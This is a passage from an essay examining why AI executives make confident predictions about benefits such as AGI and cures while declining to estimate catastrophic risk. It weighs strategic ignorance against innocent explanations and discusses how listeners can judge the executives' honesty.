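Another group saw only their own payments of $6 and $5. The stranger's payments might be the same as before, or they might be swapped, so that taking $6 would leave the stranger with $5. Students could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44 percent didn't. When the payments were in fact the same as before, nearly two-thirds of the students took the $6. The groups were small, but the result suggests that some people who act fairly when they know the consequences prefer not to know them.

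Jin and colleagues mention a theory that sellers sometimes choose not to collect data about their products so that nobody can demand it. An AI executive could similarly avoid settling on an estimate of catastrophic risk. She could survey her safety researchers anonymously in an afternoon. If she has chosen not to, "I have no number" may be true only because she has avoided learning enough to form one.

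### Innocent explanations

Executives may speak more openly about benefits than risks because they have better evidence about AI progress than about catastrophe, rather than out of self-interest. Hassabis can extrapolate from years of results in his own laboratory, and by 2030 everyone can judge whether AGI has arrived. He has no comparable trend from which to forecast human extinction. This is a good explanation for an executive who forecasts AGI but refuses to forecast either cures or catastrophe, but not for one who confidently predicts the end of disease, which depends on clinical trials, regulation and discoveries that nobody has made yet.

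Some optimistic predictions are goals. A chief executive might name a date for AGI to motivate her staff, but nobody sets a target date for a catastrophe. The executive can remove the ambiguity by saying whether her date is a target or a forecast.

Interviewers also ask about the two subjects differently. Fridman treated Hassabis's date for AGI as a serious topic, then introduced p(doom) as a "ridiculous question". If this difference in questioning caused the asymmetry in executives' answers, the asymmetry should disappear when interviewers ask equally direct questions about both.

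An executive may also have learned that risk figures are easier to misquote than claims about benefits, as happened with Amodei's 25 percent. She might then avoid giving such figures in interviews while still talking freely about cures. But she could publish her estimate and refer journalists to it.

Finally, an executive may talk mostly about benefits because she thinks catastrophe is extremely unlikely, just as an airline advertises its destinations and not its crash rate. That explains why she doesn't raise the subject, but not why she won't answer a direct question, since an honest "less than one in a million" would be good publicity.

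### Why a bad motive doesn't refute a reason

Suppose an audit found that an executive gave confident dates for cures but refused every question about catastrophe, citing uncertainty. That would be good evidence that uncertainty wasn't her real reason for silence, but it wouldn't show that anyone can estimate the risk reliably. Similarly, a tobacco company's scientist may criticize a study's small sample only because his employer wants him to, and still be right that the sample is too small.

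The executive could be consistent either by estimating the risk of catastrophe or by no longer predicting cures. Comparing how she treats good and bad news doesn't show which she should do. But if a rough estimate can help people choose precautions, as in the example of the $400 billion safety program, giving one is better than saying less about everything.

An executive's motive matters more when listeners have to take her word for something. They can use tournaments and surveys to judge whether forecasts of extinction are reliable, but they can't check whether she privately has an estimate. If she profits from silence and speaks confidently about every benefit, they have less reason to believe her when she says she has no estimate. They would have more reason to believe her if she answered follow-up questions about the rough size of the risk, or let an independent evaluator ask her safety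 team what she had told them.
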